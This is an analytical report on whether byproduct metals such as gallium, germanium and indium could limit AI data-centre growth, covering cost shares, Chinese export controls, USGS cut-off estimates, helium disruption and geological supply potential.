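Some byproducts earn more than the assumed 1% of a mine's revenue. The Mount Isa mines in Queensland, Australia, produced 288,200 tonnes of zinc in 2025, along with 90,700 tonnes of lead and about 3.6 million ounces of silver. S&P Global reports that income from the other metals cut the cash cost of the zinc to 29 cents a pound, which made the operation competitive rather than marginal.

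Ryter and colleagues simulated the copper, nickel and cobalt markets together and found that changes in cobalt demand could also substantially alter the output and prices of copper and nickel, its host metals. Earlier models had assumed no such effect. The simulation leaves out the cost and time of building new mines, so it probably overstates how responsive supply is.

For indium, 1% is a reasonable figure. If indium cost $500 a kilogram and zinc $3,000 a tonne, the 51 grams of indium that accompanied each tonne of zinc in 2016 would be worth about 0.9% as much as the zinc. Where the refinery keeps the income from indium, the mine earns nothing from it.

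The model also treats the ore's content as fixed, but mining companies can choose which part of a deposit to dig. Jordan (2017), in *Three Essays in Resource Economics and Availability*, studied more than 100 mines that produced gold, silver, copper, lead or zinc between 1991 and 2005. When the price of a metal rose, mines produced less of it in the short run, probably because they switched to poorer ore that had become profitable. Whether the metal was a main product or a byproduct did not readily explain the response.

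This weakens Barnard's contrast between the two kinds of metal, but it doesn't make byproducts easier to obtain, because it suggests that host mines may respond even less in the short run than the elasticity of 0.5 implies. Each of the five metals is a larger part of its ore than indium or gallium is.

Some metals, such as gallium, may also be far from their recovery ceiling, near which the supply curve is almost vertical. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that producers can get gallium from material that Western alumina refineries already process. Since China introduced export controls in 2023, companies have announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States, none of which needs a new mine.

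The most serious objection to the growth calculation is that a shortage of electricity would probably stop the growth long before a shortage of metal did. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centre power needs have roughly doubled every year, so about 15 of those gigawatts would have been new in 2025. If AI's use of a metal grows in proportion to the capacity added each year, and AI used 1% of the supply in 2025, it would need the whole supply only when companies were adding 1,500 gigawatts a year. All of US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

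A starting share of 10% would still require 150 gigawatts of new capacity in one year, more than the 100 gigawatts or so that Ostrovsky expects all US AI data centres to draw by the end of the decade if the trend continues. A byproduct metal is therefore likely to become the binding constraint only if AI already uses a substantial share of it, or if hardware starts to contain more of it per watt. Hardware could start to contain more indium per watt if optical links replace copper cables inside data centres.

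The earlier squeeze on other users is more plausible, because AI's share of the metal would pass 4% when companies were adding about 60 gigawatts a year. Other industries would still be using most of it then, and AI companies could try to buy it from them.

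## The case that AI buyers will get the metal they need

Market optimists argue that makers of AI accelerators can outbid other buyers for byproduct metals, even if higher prices bring out little extra metal in the short run. An accelerator contains so little of any byproduct metal that paying ten times the usual price would barely raise the cost of making it, while makers of cheaper goods would buy less or switch to something else. Some optimists add that high prices will lead refiners to recover metal that they now throw away.

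### What a dearer metal does to the cost of a chip

The argument starts from cost share, the fraction of a product's total cost spent on one input. *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on supply-chain chokepoints, sets out the rule. Let C be the cost of making one unit, p the price of the input and x the amount of it in each unit. The cost share is

θ = p × x / C

If the price rises by a small amount Δp and the manufacturer keeps the same recipe, the unit cost rises by x × Δp. Dividing by C gives

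ΔC / C = (p × x / C) × (Δp / p) = θ × (Δp / p)

If an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by θ per cent. For an input that makes up 5% of the cost, the increase is 0.05%. If the price rises to k times its original level, the unit cost rises by a fraction of at most θ × (k − 1), because the manufacturer may find a way to use less of the input.

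Nvidia's B200 accelerator costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The best guide to its byproduct metals is again the older A100, which Falk, Corrêa and colleagues ground up and dissolved in acid for *From FLOPs to Footprints* (2025). They used three acid treatments, including one chosen to bring out hard-to-detect elements such as gallium. They identified 32 elements, but not gallium, germanium, indium or hafnium. The smallest amount they list is about 4 milligrams of cadmium.

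The method may have missed trace amounts, and factories waste much of the metal they buy. The table therefore assumes 100 milligrams of each byproduct metal per accelerator, about 25 times the cadmium figure. This overstates the hafnium, since a whole wafer, which holds dozens of processors, needs only about 120 milligrams even with waste. For comparison, the last row uses the amount of copper that Falk and colleagues measured in the A100. The copper price is for the first half of 2026, and the other prices are 2025 averages.

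| Metal | Amount per accelerator | Price per kg | Cost per accelerator | Added by a tenfold price rise | Increase in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indium | 0.1 g (assumed) | $370 | $0.04 | $0.33 | 0.005% |
| Gallium | 0.1 g (assumed) | $580 | $0.06 | $0.52 | 0.008% |
| Hafnium | 0.1 g (assumed) | $3,800 | $0.38 | $3.42 | 0.05% |
| Germanium | 0.1 g (assumed) | $4,100 | $0.41 | $3.69 | 0.06% |
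| Copper | 1,374 g (measured) | $13 | $18 | $162 | 2.5% |

Gallium would have to cost about $6.4 million a kilogram, 11,000 times its 2025 price, to add 10% to the cost of a B200. A tenfold price rise is a reasonable test, because the average price of hafnium rose nearly eightfold between 2021 and 2023, from $781 to $6,130 a kilogram, according to Johnston.

This example leaves out lasers, optical fibre and power equipment, which contain most of the gallium, germanium and indium in a data centre. But a year's world output of all three metals would cost only $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion at 2025 prices. Even at ten times those prices, it would cost less than 2% of the nearly $1 trillion that the AI industry invests each year.

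The same pattern holds in other industries. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that tripling rare earth prices would raise the cost of a car by 0.1%. Since tripling a price is a 200% rise, this implies that rare earths make up about 0.05% of the car's cost. Tripling the prices of battery minerals would add about 5% to the price of electric vehicles and storage systems. Copper makes up a larger share, 10% to 15%, of the price of the transformers and power cables that data centres need.

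AI companies have also kept buying when memory, a much larger input, became more expensive. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. It also reports that Microsoft's $190 billion spending plan for its 2026 financial year includes about $25 billion for higher component prices. That $25 billion would buy at least 14 times the world's annual output of gallium, germanium and indium.

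### Who would give way

When supply is fixed, a higher price changes who gets the metal. The most a user will pay depends on the cost of its best alternative and the profit it would lose without the metal. Users with good alternatives drop out first. Many others keep buying but use less of the metal for the same function, which is called thrifting. *Artificial Intelligence* cites a US Department of Energy estimate that doubling the price would cut the amount of heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43%.

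| Metal | Main uses | Uses with an alternative | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | US: integrated circuits 73%, devices that emit or detect light 26% | Solar cells, some phone amplifiers, display LEDs | Silicon, silicon-germanium, liquid crystals |
| Indium | Mostly screen coatings worldwide | Coatings for screens and touch panels | Antimony tin oxide, silver or copper nanowires, carbon nanotubes |
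| Germanium | US, largest first: optical fibre, infrared optics, semiconductors and solar cells, radiation detectors | Infrared lenses, catalysts for making plastics | Chalcogenide glass, antimony, titanium |
| Hafnium | Mostly superalloys | Some superalloys, nuclear control rods | Zirconium, boron |

Indium is the optimists' best example. Screen makers use most of the world's supply, so a small cut in their use would free a lot of metal compared with what laser makers need. But some of the alternatives to indium that Crangle lists are still at the research stage.

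The gallium percentages are a weak guide to world use because they cover only US companies, which reported using 19 tonnes in 2025, equal to about 2% of world primary output. Schnebele gives no breakdown for the rest of the world. Tolcin ranks the uses of germanium but gives no percentages. AI companies would compete for germanium partly with buyers of infrared lenses, including armed forces. Data centres also need optical fibre, and the IEA sees few substitutes for germanium in high-performance fibre.

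Other buyers can also absorb higher prices, because the metal is a small share of what their products cost. Andy Home, a metals columnist at Reuters, notes in *A gallium lens on China's minerals dominance and how to break it* (2025) that gallium has no effect on the cost of a mobile phone or an electric vehicle. Indium has almost no effect on the cost of a television. A coating of indium tin oxide 150 nanometres thick contains about 0.8 grams of indium per square metre, worth about 30 cents. If a large television has two such coatings and the price of indium rises tenfold, the set costs about $5 more to make. The manufacturer would probably pay that. An AI company could pay far more, but the price might have to rise very far before the television manufacturer stopped buying indium.

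### Worstall's argument about extraction plants

Tim Worstall, a rare earths dealer who writes about economics, argues that shortages of these metals are really shortages of equipment. He made the case in *Don't Worry About China's Gallium and Germanium Export Bans* (The Diplomat, 2023), after China began restricting exports of the two metals.

Alumina refineries boil bauxite in caustic soda to extract alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Gallium dissolves too, and a refinery can collect it by adding a recovery unit. Worstall estimates that about 4,000 tonnes of gallium a year pass through refineries without one. That is more than four times primary output in 2025, which was about 900 tonnes. He compares his estimate with world use of perhaps 200 tonnes, but that figure is much too low given primary output alone.

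For germanium, he points to the ash from coal-fired power stations, which contains the metal at about ten times its concentration in the original coal. He estimates that a plant to recover a few tonnes a year from one power station would cost $4 million to $5 million. *Contestable monopolies, if exploited, will be contested*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, describes a similar plant producing perhaps 4 tonnes a year. At the 2025 price of refined germanium, 4 tonnes would sell for about $16 million.

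If these figures are right, such a plant could earn back its construction cost within months, even allowing for the lower value of unrefined germanium, so one would expect investors to have built many of them. *Artificial Intelligence* offers an explanation for gallium: a dominant producer can cut its price below a newcomer's costs until the newcomer fails. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan abandoned gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. The Adam Smith Institute, by contrast, calls China's position a contestable monopoly, meaning one that rivals can enter, and argues that any attempt to exploit it will attract them.

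*Rare Earths Aren't Rare* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that buyers, like producers, respond to higher prices. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, some firms that had used the metals when they were cheap decided they could do without them, and others learned to use them more efficiently.

Worstall expected the export restrictions to cause a disruption lasting several years at most. That would reassure most industries, but AI's demand could multiply in that time. The optimists' case therefore depends on refiners responding quickly, and how much metal they can add has to be judged from evidence on recovery rates and plant construction.

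### Why forecasters leave metals out

Compute forecasters could use the cost-share argument to defend leaving out raw materials, but they do not appear to have done so in print. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks logic wafers, packaging and memory, which it calls the three principal bottlenecks in AI chip production. All three have been in tight supply since 2023, which is a good reason to track them but does not show that gallium or indium is plentiful.

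The choice may simply reflect spending. The four leading chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Home valued the whole gallium market at about $550 million in 2025. An analyst who looks for bottlenecks among the largest expenses would miss gallium even if it were scarce.

The record of those three components also counts against the strongest version of the optimists' case. AI companies could pay almost any price for memory and packaging, which got them a larger share of the supply and led suppliers to build more factories, but supply still stayed tight for years.

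### How far outbidding can go

A buyer can take metal from others only while the others still have a lot of it. Suppose AI uses a share s of a fixed supply and its needs grow by a factor g. The other users must then cut their purchases by the fraction

cut = s × (g − 1) / (1 − s)

If AI uses 1% of a metal's supply and doubles its use while supply stays fixed, other buyers have to cut their use by 1%. The cut is 11% if AI starts at 10% of supply and 43% if it starts at 30%. If AI starts at 50%, other buyers have to stop buying altogether.

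The price rises by a larger percentage than other users' consumption falls. If their demand has a constant elasticity of −0.1, they buy roughly 1% less for each 10% rise in price. The price then rises by about 11% when AI doubles its needs from a 1% share of the metal, and more than triples when AI doubles them from a 10% share. AI companies could easily afford either increase, so in this calculation their purchases stop growing only when other users have no metal left to sell. Starting from a 1% share, that takes roughly eight years if AI's use of the metal keeps pace with its power use.

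Nvidia and Microsoft do not buy most of these metals themselves. The direct buyers are smaller firms that make wafers, lasers and alloys, and the metals make up a much larger share of their costs. The United States imported about 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers in 2025, worth about $120 million. Gallium makes up 48% of the compound's weight, so the wafers contained about 53 tonnes of it. At gallium's average import price, that was worth about $31 million, or about a quarter of the wafers' value.

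A tenfold rise in the gallium price would more than triple the cost of such a wafer, even though the laser or power chip made from it would cost only a little more. The wafer maker must pay for the metal before it can recover the money from customers, and a fixed-price contract may prevent it from doing so. Similarly, the IEA puts rare earths at about 40% of a magnet's cost but less than 1% of a car's value, and it expects some intermediate manufacturers to need targeted support when prices rise. AI companies could solve this by paying their suppliers in advance, but only if they know which supplier, several steps up the chain, is short of metal.

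AI buyers may not learn of a shortage in time. Most of the trade is by private contract, so there may be no open market where they can offer a higher price. If a refiner has promised its output to a screen maker, a laser maker cannot buy it until the contract ends, unless the screen maker agrees to resell. In 2025 the IEA described the markets for strategic minerals as small and opaque, which makes disruptions harder to detect. Of the 20 minerals it examined, 15 had more volatile prices than oil.

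Sometimes buyers can't get the metal even at a higher price. The IEA reported in 2026 that gallium costs about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. In an open market, traders would buy the metal in China and sell it in Europe until the gap closed, but Chinese export controls prevent that trade. When sellers aren't allowed to export, it doesn't help a buyer that the metal is a small share of its costs.

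## The case that the danger is a cut-off of supply

People who worry about a cut-off accept that AI companies could pay almost any price for gallium or indium. They fear that a government or a war could leave no metal to buy, at least for a while. Production would then stop, whereas a high price mostly moves metal from one buyer to another.

If each unit of a product needs an amount x of some input and only M is available, manufacturers can make at most M / x units, whatever they are willing to pay. If the input makes up a share θ of the product's cost, each missing dollar's worth of it holds up products that cost 1/θ dollars to make, so the loss is larger when the share is smaller. Rare earths make up about 0.05% of the cost of a car, so a carmaker that lacks $1 worth of them can't finish about $2,000 worth of cars.

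In April 2025, China introduced export controls on seven heavy rare earths, and some carmakers slowed or temporarily stopped production, according to the IEA. No comparable stoppage in AI hardware is on record.

### Where supply is concentrated

A cut-off does more harm when there are few other suppliers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Nassar and colleagues also used. The index is the sum of the squares of the percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

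On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, the use of leading AI models scored 1,149 in July 2026, about what nine companies with equal shares would score. Cloud computing scored 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100. Gallium production scored 9,804, because China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium and 99² is 9,801. Its score was 9,401 in 2020 and rose as the last significant producers outside China stopped.

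Part of this contrast arises because Akimitsu measured concentration by company for AI models but by country for minerals. Grouped by the developer's country instead, leading models scored about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026. A score by country treats all Chinese producers as a single supplier, which is appropriate for studying an export ban but not everyday pricing. Concentration also doesn't rise at every step towards the mine. Copper mining scores 1,206, about the same as the use of AI models, while the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

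Akimitsu then compared minerals in the ground with the same minerals at the mine and the refinery. Reserves are the part of a deposit that companies could extract profitably at current prices.

| Mineral | Reserves | Production | Refining or processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | No figure |
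| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |
| Gallium | No figure | 9,804 | Same as production |

The score rises at every stage that has a figure. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. Akimitsu concludes that the concentration comes mainly from where companies and governments built refineries, so other countries could reduce it by building their own.

Gallium has no reserves figure, so the argument about it rests on bauxite, which is widespread and contains more than a million tonnes of the metal. But a refinery that takes a few years to build doesn't help a company whose supply stops next month. Akimitsu accepts that new capacity takes years and sees no quick remedy for rare-earth processing or tungsten.

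### The argument about power equipment

Researchers at the Payne Institute, a policy centre at the Colorado School of Mines, think the main mineral risk lies outside the chips. In *Mineral demand from AI data centers*, Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) modelled demand for 20 materials from 2025 to 2035. They estimated how much of each material every component needs per megawatt, with separate figures for new training centres, new centres that run finished models, and older data centres.

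According to Metal Radar's *Theme of the Day*, a trade-site summary of the model, copper makes up 82% to 83% of the total weight, and 64% of the copper goes to the electricity grid. The researchers found that the supply risk came from processing particular forms of a mineral, not from the tonnage of raw material. In a later article, *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (2026), the same group names power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity as the main constraints.

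Delivery times are better evidence of risk than weight, since a shortage of a few grams of one metal can delay as much equipment as a shortage of a tonne of another. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that large power transformers take two to three years to obtain. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes multi-year backlogs for transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores.

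These are delivery queues, though, and neither copper nor steel is a byproduct. They support the view that electricity will limit AI before minor metals do, and Epoch AI had already allowed for slow transformer deliveries in its 2024 forecast. But electricity supply also depends partly on a minor metal, yttrium. *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) points out that developers who can't get enough grid power are rushing to buy gas turbines. Turbine makers use yttrium in the coatings that protect the hottest parts, and the United States relies on China for it.

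### China's export controls

China began in August 2023 by requiring exporters to get government licences to sell certain gallium and germanium products abroad, on the grounds that they were "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. According to Trivium China's *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US* (2024), similar rules followed for graphite in December 2023 and antimony in September 2024.

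Between July and October 2023, the price of gallium rose 18% in China and 68% globally, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). If the two prices were equal in July, gallium cost about 40% more outside China in October.

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced a third round of controls on chip exports to China. The next day China's commerce ministry issued Notice 46, which CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. The notice's first clause prohibits sales of dual-use items to the US military or for military purposes. The second bars exports of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", and requires stricter checks on graphite.

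In February 2025 China began requiring licences to export indium phosphide. The rule covers sales to every country and is separate from Notice 46. USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) lists indium among 17 mineral products that China has restricted or banned from export to the United States.

The second clause of Notice 46 was in force for about eleven months. China suspended it on 9 November 2025, until 27 November 2026, according to Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade restrictions. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 on 24 November 2026, the week after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*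 (2026) say the new date roughly matches the current trade truce.

The suspension is narrow. The ban on sales to the US military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and the licensing rules of 2023 and February 2025 are separate measures.

Those licensing rules probably explain why gallium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in April 2026. The ban on sales to the United States had been suspended for five months by then and had never applied to Europe. The IEA found the same fivefold gap for the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium. Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* puts the gallium price at about $2,100 a kilogram in early March 2026, up 123% from the start of 2025.

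The ban has done no obvious damage to AI hardware. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and US companies still reported using 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025. But the ban was a weak test of the argument, because AI processors contain almost no gallium and the ban did not cover TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages most of them.

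A cut-off aimed at Japan, Taiwan or South Korea would affect many more of the companies that make chips and optical parts. China took a step in that direction in February 2026, when it put 20 Japanese organisations, including Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list because it could not verify who used its dual-use exports or for what.

### What a year without Chinese metal would cost

The most detailed estimate is USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024). Its researchers estimated how the US economy would be affected if China exported no gallium or germanium to any country for a year. That is a much wider ban than the one China imposed a few weeks after the study appeared.

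They first worked out the new price outside China. Let k be the new price divided by the old one, a the price elasticity of supply and b the price elasticity of demand. If the ban removes a fraction n of the metal that users outside China normally get, after they have drawn on their stocks, the market balances when

n = kᵃ − kᵇ

The first term grows as other producers respond to the higher price, and the second shrinks as users buy less. The USGS estimated supply and demand elasticities of 0.40 and −0.53 for gallium, and 0.69 and −0.245 for germanium. Supply and demand are inelastic for both metals, but the supply elasticities are far above the near-zero value that applies once refiners recover everything they can. If producers run out of spare capacity, the model's supply curve becomes vertical.

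In the second step, the researchers used tables that record what 405 US industries buy from one another. They limited the output of industries that need gallium or germanium to what the remaining metal allowed. They then searched for the production pattern closest to the one before the ban, assuming that businesses try to carry on as usual.

| Metal cut off for a year | Price outside China | Amount available outside China | Loss of US GDP (range) | Share of loss due to higher prices |
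|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 2.6 times as high | Down 39.5% | $3.1 billion ($1.7–8.2 billion) | 6.1% |
| Germanium | Up 26% | Down 5.5% | $0.4 billion ($0.01–1.1 billion) | 2.2% |
| Both | As above | As above | $3.4 billion ($1.7–9.0 billion) | No figure |

Nearly all of the loss comes from products that companies can't make, as we would expect if the danger is a cut-off of supply. China's net exports of gallium in 2022 were 159 tonnes, worth about $92 million at the 2025 average price of $580 a kilogram. The United States alone would lose more than 30 times the value of all the missing metal. The semiconductor industry would bear 46.5% of the gallium loss.

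The split between price and quantity depends partly on the model's assumption that a company with 40% less gallium makes 40% fewer of the products that contain it. Some companies would instead use less gallium in each product, which would make the real loss smaller.

Other assumptions lower the estimate. The model leaves out foreign-made devices that the United States could no longer import because their makers had run out of gallium. It also assumes that all forms of the metal are interchangeable, although chipmakers can't use low-purity gallium.

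The least certain assumption concerns idle plants. The gallium results imply an n of about 0.86, which means that users outside China would lose about 86% of their gallium at first. Extra production elsewhere would replace slightly more than half of that loss. The USGS lists spare capacity in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan but says it is unclear how quickly those plants could start. If nobody outside China increased production, the same demand elasticity would imply a price almost 40 times as high. No elasticity is reliable that far from ordinary prices, but the calculation shows that the price depends heavily on whether idle plants restart.

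Germanium would withstand a cut-off better because users hold larger stocks and more producers operate outside China. The stocks alone could replace up to 58% of China's exports.

Even the $3.1 billion loss is only about 0.013% of US GDP. But the estimate uses data for 2021 and 2022, before most of the AI build-out, and it measures lost national income rather than how many data centres would open late.

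The USGS revised the model in 2025 with data for 2023 and ran more than 1,200 scenarios for 84 mineral commodities. This time each scenario removed only the metal that the United States gets from one country. The estimated loss to the US economy from a Chinese cut-off was $1,418 million for gallium, $805 million for germanium and $92 million for indium. The gallium loss was almost eight times the germanium loss in the 2024 study but less than twice as large in the revision, so these figures are best read as rough estimates.

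Semiconductor companies bear only about $4 million of the indium loss. The figure is small because little of the 2023 economy used indium phosphide lasers, so it doesn't show that AI could easily do without them. In the revision, a halt in South African ruthenium supplies would cost $1,249 million, nearly as much as the gallium cut-off, but the USGS puts the chance of a halt at only about 4%.

### Helium in 2026

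Helium is a comparable byproduct whose supply has actually been disrupted. It comes from natural gas, which companies process mainly for fuel. Chipmakers use it to control heat and in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. According to Tom's Hardware, it has no viable substitute in chipmaking, and Qatar produces more than a third of the world's supply.

The 2026 Middle East conflict effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, and disrupted Qatari gas supplies. That put more than a third of the world's helium at risk within weeks. The memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix began watching their helium stocks closely.

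Chip output does not appear to have fallen. Early reports mention higher prices and stockpiling but no lost production. AI chip shipments, including those of Google's own chips, kept rising later in the year. Shipments might have grown faster without the disruption, but memory had been scarce since 2023, so it's hard to isolate the effect of helium.

Helium is easier to replace than gallium because countries other than China supply most of it. The United States is a large producer, and in the USGS model, losing foreign helium would cost the US economy nothing overall, because domestic producers would gain. But helium is harder to stockpile, since it slowly escapes from storage, while gallium can be stored for years.

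Tom's Hardware also suggests that the conflict hurt gallium supply by stopping aluminium smelters in Bahrain and Qatar. That effect was probably small, because gallium comes from alumina refineries, not smelters. The conflict did restrict the supply of sulphur, which is used to make the sulphuric acid that refiners of copper, cobalt and rare earths need. Half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes through the strait. The IEA reports that China curbed its own acid exports in May 2026 as sulphur ran short.

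### Leaks and stockpiles

Sceptics object that small, valuable shipments of metal can get around export bans. For example, a trader in another country can buy Chinese gallium and resell it to an American company. Notice 46 bans such re-exports, and Thomson Reuters notes that earlier Chinese rules contained no such broad ban. The USGS's 2025 model assumes that the re-export ban works perfectly, so any evasion would make its estimates too high.

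Leaks of gallium out of China have probably been limited so far, because large ones would have closed the price gap. If the $2,100 a kilogram quoted in March 2026 was a European price, and gallium cost a fifth as much in China, a trader who moved one tonne out of China would have made almost $1.7 million before costs. The 19 tonnes that US companies used in 2025 are not a reliable measure of leaks, because some may have come from stocks, scrap or licensed exports to other countries.

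Stockpiles are a better answer to the cut-off argument, because a metal that makes up a tiny share of a product's cost is also cheap to store. The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. The high estimate based on the IEA's earlier projection is that data centres would need 93 tonnes of gallium a year. At $2,100 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost about $195 million, or about 0.02% of what the AI industry invests each year.

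However, someone has to buy the metal before the cut-off, and 93 tonnes is more than half of what China exported in 2022. A sudden order of that size would push the price up. According to the United Nations University, the US defence department was reported in 2023 to hold germanium but no gallium. Tom's Hardware reports that makers of gallium-based chips have since begun building their own reserves and approving second suppliers.

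Laser and chip makers need extremely pure gallium and finished crystals, and the IEA says producing these depends on only one or two specialised equipment suppliers. A stockpile of raw gallium would be of little use to a laser maker whose only source of purified metal was in China, so buyers would need to hold wafers too.

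## How far byproduct output can rise when prices rise

People who expect byproduct metals to limit compute disagree with market optimists mainly about how much more gallium, germanium and indium refiners could extract from the material they already process. Geologists have estimated that amount, and economists have measured how output responded to past price changes.

### Estimating the supply potential

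The most detailed estimates come from Max Frenzel, a geologist formerly at the Helmholtz Institute Freiberg in Germany, and his co-authors. *Assessing the supply potential of high-tech metals* (Frenzel, Tolosana-Delgado and Gutzmer, 2015) sets out the general method. It multiplies ore tonnage, byproduct content and recovery rate, as in the output formula given earlier, but does so mine by mine and uses the highest recovery rate that existing technology allows. It excludes ore below the cut-off grade, the lowest concentration at which the byproduct earns more than it costs to extract.

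Estimating byproduct supply from average grades instead of individual mines can give the wrong answer. Suppose two zinc mines each ship a million tonnes of concentrate a year, with 150 grams of indium per tonne at one mine and 10 grams at the other. If the cut-off grade is 100 grams per tonne, an estimate based on the 80-gram average would count no indium as worth extracting. But the first mine's concentrate is above the cut-off and contains 150 tonnes of indium a year.

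Few mines publish the byproduct content of their ore, so Frenzel and his co-authors collected chemical analyses from the scientific literature and worked out how concentrations vary within each type of deposit. They then drew values at random from those distributions many times to get a range of likely totals. *Annual Production of Gallium und Germanium could be much higher* (2016), a press release from HZDR, the research centre that includes the Freiberg institute, gives 95% ranges for gallium and germanium. Frenzel's *An abundance of key elements* gives a minimum for indium.

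| Metal | Host ores counted | Output in 2014 (tonnes) | Supply potential in 2014 (tonnes a year) | Potential ÷ 2014 output | Recent output (tonnes) | Minimum potential ÷ recent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Bauxite, zinc ore, coal | 440 | 2,900–10,400 | 7–24 | 900 (2025) | 3.2 |
| Germanium | Zinc ore, coal | 165 | 1,200–4,300 | 7–26 | 210 (2022) | 5.7 |
| Indium | Zinc ore, copper ore | About 730 | At least 1,500 | At least 2 | 1,100 (2025) | 1.4 |

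The last column assumes that the potential has not changed since 2014. In *Quantifying the relative availability of high-tech by-product metals*, Frenzel, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2017) give a central estimate of the potential of about ten times output for gallium and germanium and about three times for indium.

A ratio of 10 means that refiners extract a tenth of the metal they could extract profitably, so they could raise output up to tenfold without more host ore. At a ratio of 1, they already extract all the metal that is profitable to extract, and output can grow only if mines dig more host ore, extraction becomes cheaper, or the price rises enough to make poorer ore worthwhile.

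Indium output has the least room to rise. It has grown by about 50% since 2014, or 3.8% a year, and at that rate it would reach the 2014 minimum potential in about 2033. Gallium output has grown by 6.7% a year and would reach its minimum in about 2043. Frenzel and his co-authors proposed a similar indicator, the time to maximum extraction as a byproduct, and also concluded that indium would probably reach its limit first. *On the current and future availability of gallium* (Frenzel, Ketris and colleagues, 2016) did not project that gallium output would use up the minimum potential before 2050, but it allowed for growth in bauxite and zinc mining.

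AI demand could shorten these times. Suppose AI uses 1% of each metal, its use grows 1.79-fold a year in line with power demand, and everyone else's use stays constant. Total demand would then pass the minimum potential after about six years for indium, nine for gallium and eleven for germanium. As with the earlier growth calculations, a shortage of electricity would probably slow AI's growth before then.

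Germanium's room for growth is also less secure than its ratio suggests. Frenzel, Ketris and Gutzmer estimated in *On the geological availability of germanium* that proven reserves contain at least 119,000 tonnes of recoverable germanium, about 112,000 in coal and 7,000 in zinc ore. Most of the potential therefore depends on coal, and it would shrink if power companies burned less of the coal that is rich in germanium.

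On Frenzel's supply curves, gallium from bauxite is still on the gently sloping part, where a higher price makes more ore worth treating. Germanium and indium from zinc ore are close to the vertical part, where a higher price adds little output. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) warned that demand beyond the byproduct supply would require more expensive sources of indium.

These estimates describe how much would be profitable to produce at 2014 prices. Indium averaged about $705 a kilogram that year, nearly twice its 2025 average of $370, so potential output at 2025 prices was probably somewhat smaller.

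### Why refiners leave metal behind

Refiners do not extract all the byproduct metal that they apparently could at a profit, which Frenzel attributes to missing extraction equipment and small markets. Smelters invest in their main product, and a large smelter that began recovering a byproduct could add enough supply to lower its own selling price.

With the USGS's demand elasticity of −0.245, a germanium plant that adds 10% to world supply, about 21 tonnes, lowers the price by about a third unless demand also grows. An investor who calculates the return at today's price will therefore overestimate it badly. Estimates that a cheap plant will pay for itself within months have to allow for this price drop, although a buyer could remove much of the risk by guaranteeing a price for several years.

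An analysis led by Elizabeth Holley, a mining engineer at Colorado School of Mines, concluded that existing US mines already dig up all the critical minerals the country needs each year but discard many of them, including gallium, in their waste. Holley regards recovery as the hard part and calls for more research and policy support to make it economical.

### How output has followed prices

Elasticity measures how much refiners increased output when prices rose, rather than how much metal they could extract (the supply potential). The most detailed elasticity estimates for gallium and germanium come from the USGS's study of Chinese export restrictions, which related world primary output to inflation-adjusted prices using 49 yearly observations for gallium and 62 for germanium.

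Such comparisons are difficult because output also affects price. A new plant raises output and lowers the price, which can make it look as if producers supply less when prices rise. The USGS economists therefore used only the part of the price changes they could predict from the price of silicon metal, presumably because silicon competes with both metals in some uses and has little to do with extracting them. They also let each year's output depend on the previous year's, which separates the first-year response from the long-run one.

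| Metal | Source | Within a year | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | USGS | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Germanium | USGS | 0.69 | 1.23 |
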